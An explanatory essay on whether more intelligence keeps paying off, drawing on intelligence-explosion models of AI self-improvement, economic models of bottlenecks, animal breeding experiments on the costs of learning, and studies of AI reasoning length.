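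The writer Ramez Naam expected the difficulty of designing smarter minds to rise steeply. In his model, the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could do twice the team's work, but that is only enough to design a mind about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70 percent as intelligent as the AI itself. The essayist Gwern Branwen pointed out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could match its own intelligence with almost no work by copying itself, so it only has to work on the next improvement. Gwern also objected that Naam held the amount of computation fixed, when an AI could use more for the harder steps. Whether the extra computation is worth buying depends on its price, which Naam's model leaves out.

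### Logarithmic growth and the choice of scale

In a 2018 post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to argue that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. For more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms had improved exponentially, but the best programs' ratings had risen in almost a straight line. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 100-point lead should win 64 percent of the time.

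Felten suggested that designing machines might be like chess. If the speed of progress is proportional to the logarithm of a machine's intelligence, a machine with an intelligence of a million improves only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of a thousand. Intelligence then grows roughly as T log T over time T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. He accepted that nobody could know for sure whether machine design works this way.

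In Felten's model, each unit of intelligence arrives slightly sooner than the one before, so if the machine's running costs are the same every month, each unit is also slightly cheaper. But each doubling of intelligence takes longer and costs more than the last. The model therefore gives a good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, but an agent that values every unit equally would have no reason to stop.

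The evidence from chess also depends on the choice of scale. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points gained multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so when ratings rise in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better. The same problem arises in measuring an AI's reliability. If each improvement halves an AI's rate of mistakes, the average time between mistakes doubles each time, while its success rate rises by smaller and smaller amounts towards 100 percent.

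An agent can decide whether to improve by looking at its own goals. If the owner of a chess program earns a fixed prize for each win, the owner's earnings depend on the percentage of games won. A program that already beats its opponents 99 percent of the time would win 99.9 percent after gaining another 400 rating points. Its odds of winning would improve tenfold, but the owner would earn less than one extra prize per hundred games.

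### Estimates of the feedback in AI software

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the question in a form that people can try to measure. It considers AI that can do all AI research but has a fixed amount of hardware, so it can progress only by improving software.

Their simplest example starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, each AI needs half as much computing power, so the same hardware can run two of them. The next doubling of efficiency takes more papers, but there are also more AIs to write them. The table compares two cases, one where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last and one where it takes one and a half times as many.

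| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Months taken | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Progress slows down when the number of papers needed for each improvement grows faster than the number of AIs, and speeds up when it grows more slowly. Improvements get harder to find in both cases. If progress could keep speeding up in this way without limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

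Forethought expresses this balance as r, the number of times software doubles in capacity each time the total research done on it doubles. Automated progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes as long as the last.

People can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing past improvements in software with the growth in the number of human researchers. Using this method, the research group Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common method for planning and scheduling), 1.6 for how efficiently AI learns from trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. All the central estimates except the one for chess are above 1, but the range for image recognition extends below 1.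 The number of researchers is also only a rough measure of research effort, since it ignores how good they are.

Forethought adjusted these figures by judgement. Counting new abilities might double r, and so might counting techniques that improve a model after its main training, which led to a best guess of between 1 and 4. Forethought then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and an AI with fixed hardware would not. The adjustments are about as large as the differences between the estimates, and the final range does not show whether progress would speed up or slow down. Forethought also expects r to fall eventually, reaching zero when no further improvement is possible.

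Progress can be fast for a while even when r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. If r is 3 instead, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### The time each cycle takes

Ord argues that models like this make the most extreme kind of explosion look easier than it is. They treat improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can help. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

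He proved that capability can grow towards infinity by a finite date only if two conditions hold. The gains must add up to an unlimited total, and the generation times must add up to a finite one. If every generation takes a month, there are only twelve in a year, and twelve finite gains make a finite total however large they are. Generations of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on are also too slow, because their total has no limit. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Yampolskiy's shrinking gains would then reach infinity, but Walsh's would not at any speed.

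No real process will reach infinity, but the result helps predict how far one might accelerate. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. An AI can revise the software around a model in seconds, but he expects those improvements to run out quickly if the model stays the same. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle at a fast but steady rate when the cycles can get no shorter, and finally level off. Even if research sped up tenfold and then accelerated no further, it would bring a decade of progress every year.

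Ord's result also implies that an estimate of r over part of the curve cannot settle whether growth explodes, because that depends on the whole curve. An r above 1 is evidence for an explosion but does not confirm it, and an r below 1 does not rule one out.

### Slowing progress that still pays

Whether progress speeds up is a separate question from whether the next gain is worth its cost. Suppose a firm rents the hardware in the table for £1 million a month. It uses the improved software in a service whose computing bill is £100 million a year, and each doubling of efficiency halves that bill. The firm expects to benefit from each doubling for one year.

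If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the third doubling costs £4.5 million and saves £12.5 million. The fourth costs £6.75 million and saves only £6.25 million, so the firm should stop after three. Each of those three was well worth buying, even though progress was slowing throughout.

If the number of papers needed rises by only half with each doubling, progress accelerates, but the firm should still stop eventually. Each doubling costs a quarter less than the one before but saves only half as much. The eighth is worth buying, but the ninth costs about £200,000 and saves only £195,000.

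The firm might also find new uses for cheap computing, which would keep its savings from shrinking. If every doubling were worth £50 million, the firm should buy eight in the slowing case and never stop buying in the accelerating one. An estimate of r describes how much research the next improvement needs, but someone still has to estimate what that improvement would be worth.

### Intelligence and physical work

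More intelligence may achieve little if a goal also depends on other things. Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is worth little while the other is fixed. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that intelligence and physical work are complements. They count as physical work anything that has to happen in person or with physical equipment, including surgery and classroom teaching. AI could keep improving a school's teaching materials, for example, but the pupils would still need a teacher and a suitable room. Kording and Marinescu call this limit on the gains from more intelligence "intelligence saturation".

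In their model, the output Y depends on physical work P and intelligence I:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ sets the importance of physical work, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If the two inputs are equally important and ρ is −1, the formula becomes 2PI/(P + I). The table compares this case with one where the inputs replace each other fairly easily, with physical work kept at 1 in both.

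| Intelligence | Output with complements (ρ = −1) | Output with substitutes (ρ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |

Output stays below 2 at any level of intelligence if the inputs are complements, but has no upper limit if they are substitutes. Much of the disagreement between economists who expect AI to have modest effects and AI researchers who expect enormous ones could therefore be about the value of ρ.

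When output has a ceiling, how much intelligence is worth buying still depends on its price. Raising intelligence from 10 to 100 adds about a fiftieth as much output per unit as raising it from 1 to 10, so it would be a far worse purchase at the same price per unit. But Kording and Marinescu report that the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. At that rate, the price would fall fiftyfold in just under three years, and the extra intelligence would then add as much output per dollar as the earlier units did. An agent could keep buying intelligence as the price fell, although each purchase would add less to its output than the one before.

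Improving something other than intelligence might still bring a larger gain. When intelligence is 10, doubling the physical work raises output from 1.82 to 3.33, while multiplying intelligence by ten raises it only to 1.98. This states Kruel's point about sensors more exactly.

Kording and Marinescu took their main value of ρ from a study of how easily manufacturers can replace workers with machines, not from a measurement of how well intelligence can replace physical work. Their other evidence is indirect. Information technology's contribution to economic growth peaked in the 1990s and 2000s at no more than one percentage point a year, although computing power was growing far faster. In late 2024, American workers reported that generative AI saved them time equal to 1.4 percent of the whole workforce's hours. Both figures are consistent with saturation, but they could also be low because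 new technology takes time to spread, and the chatbots of 2024 were less capable than the coding agents researchers use now.

They also cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the number of researchers keeps rising while each one contributes less to growth. This is good evidence that ideas have become harder to find, but weaker evidence that a shortage of physical inputs is the reason, since researchers may have found the easiest ideas first.

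### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, leads to the same kind of ceiling. If a share x of a job cannot go any faster, speeding up the rest can never make the whole job more than 1/x times as fast. If the rest goes s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (x + (1 − x)/s)

For example, a research project might take 100 days, with 80 spent thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. It would take 28 days if thinking were ten times as fast and 20.8 days if thinking were a hundred times as fast. Faster thinking alone can't bring it below 20. If waiting makes up half of the original time, the formula becomes 2s/(1 + s), which is Kording and Marinescu's formula with physical work at 1.

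Lambert applies the law to AI companies. He writes that a researcher gains a great deal from three or four AI agents, but few people can find enough useful work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to produce similar solutions. Computing power is scarce, and managers have to decide who gets it. He therefore expects AI to speed up its own development without starting an explosion, with progress closer to linear than exponential.

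His argument is strongest while people direct the work. An AI that could choose good tasks would remove the limit set by how many tasks a person can think of, although Interconnects predicts that AI managers will soon have the same difficulty. Running more agents is also different from building a better one, which might be less likely to repeat what the others have tried.

### A simulation of smarter experimenters

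Experiments may limit even a very intelligent researcher. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make discoveries by choosing which ideas to test. An agent's intelligence, β, is its chance of picking out the best useful idea. Otherwise it chooses at random and may be lucky. If a share u of the ideas are useful, the chance that it tests a useful one is:

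β + (1 − β)u

If half the ideas are useful, an agent with a β of 0.9 has a 95 percent chance of choosing a useful one and an agent with a β of 0.1 has a 55 percent chance, so the smarter agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If 1 percent are useful, it is 8.3 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, its advantage rises toward a limit of nine times, the ratio of the two β values. In the full simulation, the smarter agent was between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast, with the smallest advantage on the easiest task. When each test took a hundred times as long, even an agent that always chose the best idea took about 95 times as long to finish.

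The ceiling comes from how Luuk defined intelligence. Because β is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so nothing can be more than ten times as fast as an agent whose β starts at 0.1. The simulation also fixes the time each test takes. A smarter agent can't invent a quicker test or settle several ideas with one experiment. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration and accepts that tests can be very fast when the work is entirely digital. His assumption is more realistic for some physical research, such as the search for the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012.

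### Thinking around a bottleneck

Better thinking can sometimes reduce the need for other inputs. Yudkowsky remarked that a rational agent will look for a way around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks do not try to push out a rod that slows their reaction. In the 100-day project, an agent that found a way to halve the waiting time would raise the greatest possible speed-up from fivefold to tenfold.

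Forethought suggests that AI researchers might do this with limited computing power by catching mistakes before running an experiment, stopping it as soon as the result is clear, or learning from smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power in training. AI researchers could also shorten training. If they made it 30 times as efficient, they could train a model with ten times as much effective computation in a third of the time.

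Agents may also be able to replace an input altogether. Kording and Marinescu accept that saturation would disappear if technology turned enough physical tasks into virtual ones. For example, an engineer who can test a bridge accurately in a computer model needs fewer physical prototypes. However, the engineer still has to build the bridge, and the model is reliable only if somebody has checked it against real bridges. Forethought concedes that workarounds could slow AI progress and substantially lower r. An agent facing a bottleneck therefore has to compare the cost of working around it with the cost of buying more of the scarce input.

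### A proven limit in matrix multiplication

For some problems, mathematicians have proved a limit on how good a solution can be. One of the most important is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which computers do constantly. The usual method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and researchers then tried to find the smallest possible exponent. As Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain, the exponent cannot be below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers.

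Progress became extremely slow. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the best known exponent only from 2.37287 to 2.37286. The computer scientist François Le Gall said in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that improvements since 1987 had been small and very hard to get. Anyone judging from that record would have expected little from the next attempt.

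*OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI used an internal AI model to lower the exponent of matrix multiplication to 9/4, or 2.25. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon gave an explicit version of the method. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, with the exponent formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that this rules out the old hope of multiplying matrices almost as fast as a computer can write them down.

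For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the change from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the number of steps to about a third, ignoring constant factors. An exponent of 2 would have cut it by another factor of ten, but no level of intelligence can achieve that. Further work on lowering the exponent now has no value because it cannot succeed. Only a proof could establish when little was left to find, although the years of tiny improvements before 2026 had looked like a sign of it.

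Few limits are this definite. Ord notes that progress might also stop because of the type of chip, the kind of algorithm or a lack of training data, and an AI might get past such limits by changing its approach. Even with the matrix result, engineers can still make practical gains by building better chips, exploiting patterns in particular matrices or accepting approximate answers.

### Hard problems and small advantages

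Some critics have argued that the mathematics of hard problems will keep AI from achieving much more than people do. They draw on computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For many important problems, every known method of finding the perfect answer takes steeply more work as the problem grows, in the worst case. A much more intelligent machine might therefore solve only slightly larger problems than a person can, and gain only slightly from doing so.

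In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern objects to each step of that argument. Real problems are often easier than the worst case, and an answer need not be perfect to be useful. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length. An agent can also change the problem. A robot that struggles to navigate a warehouse will do much better if someone puts barcodes on the floor.

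Two agents facing the same mathematical limit can also perform very differently in practice, because complexity theory ignores constant factors. One machine may be a thousand times as fast as another even though the work grows equally steeply for both. Looking ahead in chess gets much harder with each extra move, yet computers still play far better than people.

Gwern's other main point is that a small advantage can have large effects. An investor who earns 6 percent a year instead of 5 percent will have a third more money after 30 years. The chess program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016, while Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent in a single game against Carlsen. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

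These examples show that intelligence is still useful in complex situations, but they don't show that more of it is always worthwhile. A program that wins 99.8 percent of its matches has almost nothing left to gain against that opponent. Some gains are also a rival's loss, as when two firms compete for one contract. Gwern himself observes that closing the last fraction of a percent between a solution and perfection can take enormous amounts of computation. A shipping company with thin profit margins would gain a great deal by cutting 2 percent from the length of its routes, but once they were within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible, further computing could easily cost more than the fuel it saved.

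## What animals pay for better brains

Intelligence has drawbacks for animals too, and biologists can measure some of them. A brain that learns faster may help an animal find food or avoid predators, but it also uses energy the animal could have used to grow or breed. Natural selection favours a better brain only if it improves the animal's fitness, which is its success in surviving and leaving offspring.

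In 1999, the neuroscientist Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues improved the memory of mice by making their brains produce more of a receptor involved in learning. By 2011, nobody had reported a wild population with the same change. If better memory is useful and such a small change can provide it, why hasn't the change already evolved?

### Two kinds of trade-off

One possible answer is that too much of an ability can make an animal worse at the very task it is for. Suppose a bird feeds on bushes that have 100 berries each and are five minutes' flight apart. It finds 45 berries in its first minute at a bush, 83 in the first three minutes and nearly all of them in ten. If it always leaves after one minute, it gets 7.5 berries per minute, including flying time. If it stays for three minutes, it gets 10.4, and if it stays for ten, only 6.7. If F(t) is the number of berries found after t minutes and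 T is the flying time, the best time to leave is when:

F′(t) = F(t) / (t + T)

The left side is the bird's current rate of finding berries, and the right side is its average rate for the whole trip. A more persistent bird does better up to about three minutes and worse after that.

Drugs that help people concentrate seem to have a similar effect. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil, which keeps people alert, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In 2009, Farah and colleagues gave people amphetamines before a word-association test. Low scorers improved, but high scorers got worse. This would make sense if the drugs make people stick with an idea for longer, which helps those who give up too early and harms those who already stop at about the right time. The harm then comes from too much persistence rather than too much intelligence, since a more intelligent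 bird would be better at judging when to leave the bush.

Improving one ability can also make an animal worse at something else. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. But Shereshevskii found faces hard to remember, because every change of expression made them look different to him. Other trade-offs involve the rest of the body. A wider pelvis would make it easier for women to give birth to babies with large heads. The usual explanation for why women don't have one is that it would make walking less efficient.

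When an animal has reached the best balance between two traits, improving either one does more harm than good. For example, an animal might divide 100 units of energy between its brain and its immune system, with each contributing the square root of what it receives. The best division is 50 units each. Moving 10 units to the brain would raise the brain's contribution by 0.67 but lower the immune system's by 0.75. An animal that gave its brain only 30 units would gain from the same move.

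Evolution doesn't always reach the best balance, and the best balance can change. A mutation that improved memory but required more food might have been fatal in an ancient famine but harmless to someone who can easily get more food today.

### Breeding fruit flies to learn

A simpler explanation for the puzzle is that the right mutations hardly ever occur. The biologist Tadeusz Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* (2010), compared this with the idea that better learning has drawbacks that hold it back. If useful mutations are scarce, breeders should find learning hard to improve. If the drawbacks are the obstacle, breeders should be able to improve learning quickly by favoring good learners more strongly than nature does, but the animals should get worse at something else.

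Kawecki and his colleague Frederic Mery tried this with fruit flies. In each generation, they gave the flies two places to lay eggs, one flavoured with orange and the other with pineapple, and added bitter quinine to one of them. Three hours later they offered both flavours again without quinine, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which flavour to avoid therefore left more offspring. Mery and Kawecki switched the bitter flavour each generation so that a fixed preference for one flavour would not help the flies.

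The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Within about two dozen generations, all the selected populations learned well. They still remembered the bitter flavour after three hours, while unselected flies forgot most of what they had learned within an hour. They were also better at learning to avoid a smell that came with violent shaking, so the improvement was not specific to fruit or egg-laying. But when another experiment tried to breed flies directly for avoiding a smell paired with shaking, they did not improve.

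The flies that learned better had shorter lives, and their larvae were weaker competitors. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that the trade-off also worked in reverse: long-lived flies learned almost 40 percent less well than others when young, although the difference disappeared with age. In another experiment, breeding flies to cope with poor food as larvae also made them worse at learning. Finding these links in both directions makes coincidence less likely.

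The experiments suggest that fruit flies could have evolved to learn better long ago, and that the drawbacks of better learning may be why they did not. But those drawbacks may be larger when a breeder selects for rapid improvement. Over thousands of generations, natural selection might produce the same learning through mutations that do less harm to the rest of the fly.

### Guppies with larger brains

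Researchers have also bred animals for brain size. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues began with three groups of 75 pairs of guppies. From each group they bred two lines, one from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their body size and one from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the smallest. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed in brain size by 9 percent.

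The researchers then trained females to find food near a card with either two or four symbols on it. Large-brained females were better at learning which card to choose, but large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring, and the females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks.

The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test had shown better learning. A large brain needs more energy, so large-brained fish might have been hungrier and fed more during training, which would have given them more chances to learn. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied that every fish had fed every day, and that large-brained females were no more eager than the others to eat an unfamiliar food. The food test involved only 24 fish, so it could have missed a moderate difference in appetite.

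Later experiments had mixed results. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males were faster at learning the way through a maze to a female. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* (2020) reports that brain size did not predict how 96 females learned a task in which the correct choice kept reversing. The lines differed more by then than in the first experiment, and two generations before this test the gap was already 15.4 percent in brain size and 11.9 percent in the number of neurons. A larger brain may therefore help guppies with some kinds of learning but not others.

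A larger brain can also help guppies stay alive. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, put 800 guppies in each of six artificial streams, half with large brains and half with small. After several weeks, they added a pike cichlid, a fish that eats guppies, to each stream. Thirteen weeks later, 50.2 percent of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 43.6 percent of the small-brained ones. For males, the figures were 38.3 and 40.0 percent, which is not a significant difference. Large-brained males are more colourful, and Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that this makes them easier for predators to see.

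The experiment left out much of the downside of a larger brain. The researchers gave the guppies almost as much food as they could eat, and they counted survivors but not offspring. The large-brained females were 15 percent more likely to survive, but that advantage would disappear if each survivor had over 13 percent fewer offspring than a small-brained survivor. Whether a larger brain is worth having probably depends on how many predators and how much food a stream has.

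### Mice that eat more and wasps that lose little

In 1995, the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that human ancestors could support larger brains because their guts had shrunk. The guppies' smaller guts fit this idea, but in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello was wary of applying the result to other species and hoped for similar work on mammals such as mice.

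Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, tested mice from lines bred for a high or low metabolic rate, the amount of energy an animal uses at rest. Mice with a high metabolic rate learned faster to poke their noses into the correct opening for sugar water and to avoid a bottle of bitter water. Their brains were no larger than those of the other mice, but the connections between their neurons strengthened more after stimulation. Their livers, hearts and kidneys were larger.

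These mice ate more instead of giving up one organ to improve another, as the guppies seem to have done. Eating more is easy in a laboratory but could be dangerous when food is scarce. The evidence is limited because there was only one line with a high metabolic rate and one with a low rate, and two lines can come to differ by chance. Goncerzewicz and colleagues calculated that chance was unlikely to explain the difference in the neurons' connections, but they made no such calculation for the learning tests.

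Fast learning did little detectable harm to a parasitoid wasp, an insect that lays its eggs in the pupae of flies. In *What are the costs of learning?*, Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019) tested wasps they had bred for ten generations to associate a colour with finding a host. The wasps' score rose from 23 to 34, on a scale where 0 means no learning and 100 a perfect preference for the right colour. The selected wasps were no smaller than unselected ones, had similar fat reserves, and produced about as many eggs and offspring. Their memory over the five days after training was at least as good.

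The selected wasps did not have significantly shorter lives either, but this result does not rule out a substantial reduction. The best estimate was that a selected wasp was 22 percent more likely to die at any given time than an unselected one, with an uncertainty range from 12 percent less likely to 69 percent more likely.

Liefting and colleagues also looked for hidden disadvantages of fast learning by no longer breeding some of the lines for it. If fast learning reduces survival or reproduction, natural selection should gradually remove it. After 22 generations, these wasps still learned better than unselected ones, but not as well as wasps from lines that the researchers had kept selecting occasionally. Fast learning therefore seems to have had some disadvantage, but probably a small one under comfortable laboratory conditions.

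### Whether cleverer animals do better

Breeding experiments can show what animals lose when their cognition improves, but they often leave out the dangers and shortages that determine how much better cognition helps in nature. Other researchers test ordinary animals and then follow them to see which survive and breed. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 such studies of 26 species, mostly birds. The studies reported 211 relationships between a test of cognition and some measure of fitness. Of these, 149 were not statistically significant. In 48, animals with better scores had higher fitness, and in 14 they had lower fitness.

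Sorting results this way is called vote counting. It ignores the size of each effect and treats effects that a study was too small to detect as absent. Suppose fast learning raises a bird's chance of surviving the winter from 50 to 60 percent, which would be a large evolutionary advantage. A study comparing 40 fast learners with 40 slow ones would find a significant difference only about one time in seven, and would otherwise be counted as showing no relationship.

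If cognition had nothing to do with fitness, chance would still produce about five significant positive results and five significant negative ones among 211, at the usual threshold. There were many more, especially positive ones. However, larger studies were less likely to report a significant relationship, although a real effect should be easier to detect with more animals. Researchers may have left many small studies unpublished because the results weren't significant. Of the 62 significant relationships, 43 held only under certain conditions, such as in one sex or age group. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance, so some may have tried several analyses and reported the one that gave a significant result.

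Most of the tests measured abilities much narrower than intelligence, such as how quickly a bird learned to tell two shapes apart. Madden and colleagues found that significant relationships were more likely for broader abilities, such as problem-solving. They were also more likely for survival than for reproduction, perhaps because many of the animals live for years and the studies often counted young from only one season.

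The lack of a relationship is hard to interpret even in a large study. If a species has reached the best balance between the costs and benefits of learning, animals that learn slightly faster than average should do about as well as the rest, as the cost claim would predict. But researchers would also find no relationship if learning hardly mattered, or mattered only in rare emergencies. Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues (2025), in *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, note that most studies last only two or three years, so they may miss unusually harsh seasons. In social species, less skilled animals may also benefit from following those that know where the food is.

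The benefits are clearest where an ability has an obvious use. Mountain chickadees hide food and depend on finding it again in winter. Those that do better on tests of spatial memory are more likely to survive, and populations that face harsher winters have better memories. The difference between populations remains when researchers raise nestlings from several of them in the same conditions, so it is probably genetic. Better memory seems to help chickadees more where winters are harsher.

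A disadvantage in one part of life can also offset a benefit in another. Female great tits that solved a problem set by researchers laid more eggs than those that did not, but were more likely to abandon their nests. According to Sol and colleagues, selection on problem-solving was weak or absent overall.

### The pheasants that were slow to change their minds

Pheasants that seem to be worse learners can survive better. For *The quick are the dead* (2018), Madden, Langley and colleagues raised chicks in Devon and taught them where to find mealworms, then moved the worms. In one year, for example, they moved them from wells with a blue border to wells with a green one. They measured how quickly each chick adjusted, a test of reversal learning, and released the birds into the wild at ten weeks old. Of 154 birds with complete results, 76 were still alive about two months later. The survivors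 had been roughly 30 percent slower at reversal learning than the birds that died.

The pattern was similar in both years of the experiment but statistically significant by itself only in the first. The speed measure adds some doubt. The researchers compared each bird's first 15 choices with its last 15, so a bird that adjusted almost at once would have had little room to improve and could have counted as slow.

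Madden and colleagues considered three explanations. Fast reversal learning might take energy or brain tissue away from something else, but the fast birds were no lighter at release and no worse at learning the first rule. Fast birds might also be bolder and wander into danger. They did explore more as chicks, but exploration did not predict survival. The third possibility is that inflexibility was useful on that farm, where feeders steadily supplied grain. A bird that kept returning to the same feeder would have got to know the area and met fewer predators.

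Sol and colleagues suggest instead that the survivors were good at forming strong associations, which are hard to undo. If so, slow reversal would be a sign of good learning. But birds that learned the first rule quickly were, if anything, slightly faster at reversing it, which counts against this idea.

Madden and colleagues also say that biologists usually call slow learning "poor" performance, which may discourage them from looking for cases where slow learning helps. That would be a mild form of overrating intelligence, but Madden and colleagues did not measure what biologists believe.

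### The growth of human brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky used evolution to argue that the returns to intelligence can stay high. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over about three million years. Kawecki reports that an adult's brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest, and that an infant's can use half. Yudkowsky reasoned that if the returns to larger brains had fallen steeply, natural selection should have stopped enlarging an organ that uses so much energy early on. He thought improvements in how the brain worked might have made each increase in size more valuable.

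Brain growth shows that the benefits of a slightly larger brain outweighed the drawbacks for long periods, but not that the benefits were rising. The drawbacks may have been shrinking, for example because hunting and cooking provided more energy from each meal. Much of the benefit could also have come from outwitting other people. Larger brains could then have spread because they helped some individuals at the expense of others, as with the two firms that both pay for an improvement and end up evenly matched again.

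Human brains have not grown much in the past 300,000 years, which suggests that the drawbacks of further growth eventually came to equal the benefits. But the benefits could still have been large at that point. Suppose a further increase in brain size would have been worth three times the energy it used, but the baby's larger head would have killed many mothers in childbirth. Brains would have stopped growing because of the size of the pelvis, even though more intelligence would still have been very useful. Because the stopping point depended on human bodies and food supplies, it does not show how useful more intelligence would be to something with different limits.

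### What carries over to machines

Unlike a baby's head, a computer doesn't have to fit through a pelvis, and its energy supply is far less restricted. A resting adult uses about 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. A large data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts, more than ten million times as much as a brain. Its owners can buy more electricity if the results are worth the price, whereas an animal may have to shrink another organ to free up energy for a larger brain.

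Many users can also share the cost of improving an AI model. Once a company has trained a model, it can copy it at little cost, though running each copy still takes computing power. An improvement that would be too expensive for one user may therefore be well worth buying for a million. Animals can't share an improvement this way, because every guppy with a large brain has to grow its own.

Another limit on evolution is that a mutation usually spreads only if it helps the animals that have it now. An engineer can make a system temporarily worse to make it much better later, and so might find a worthwhile large change even where evolution has stopped because no small change is worthwhile.

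The particular trade-offs in these experiments, such as smaller guts and shorter lives, are therefore a poor guide to the trade-offs of the next improvement to an AI. The stronger parallel is that the value of an ability depends on the conditions in which an agent uses it. Learning faster may help an AI a lot in an unfamiliar and changing environment, but only a little if it does the same simple task every day.

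Learning also has drawbacks that don't depend on having a body. Liefting and colleagues point out that an animal may perform badly while it is learning, and that one that learns very quickly may act on information that turns out to be wrong. A machine that learns from experience faces both problems. If it changes its behaviour after one misleading result, more computing power will not necessarily help, and it may have to wait for more evidence.

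## What more thinking and better models buy in AI systems

An AI model can answer the same question after a little thinking or a lot. Many of the best current systems are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and users usually pay for each one. Researchers call the computation a trained model uses to answer a question its test-time compute. By varying it, they can measure the marginal benefit of thinking far more exactly than biologists can measure the benefit of a larger brain, because a guppy can't attempt the same maze with brains of two different sizes.

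### Making a model think for longer

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested three small reasoning models on mathematics problems ranging from school arithmetic to a hard American competition. Whenever a model was about to end its reasoning, the researchers blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait" to make it continue. They could repeat this any number of times.

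AI models can overthink, which means reasoning past the point where it helps. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent as average thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at 15,980 tokens. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on all three sets of problems.

The researchers forced the extra thinking with the word "Wait", which hints that something is wrong. A pupil may likewise change a correct answer if a teacher keeps asking "Are you sure?" The experiment shows that a model can do worse when made to continue after it would have stopped, not that models choose to think for too long. These models were also fairly easy to mislead, since they were small ones that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its much larger R1 model.

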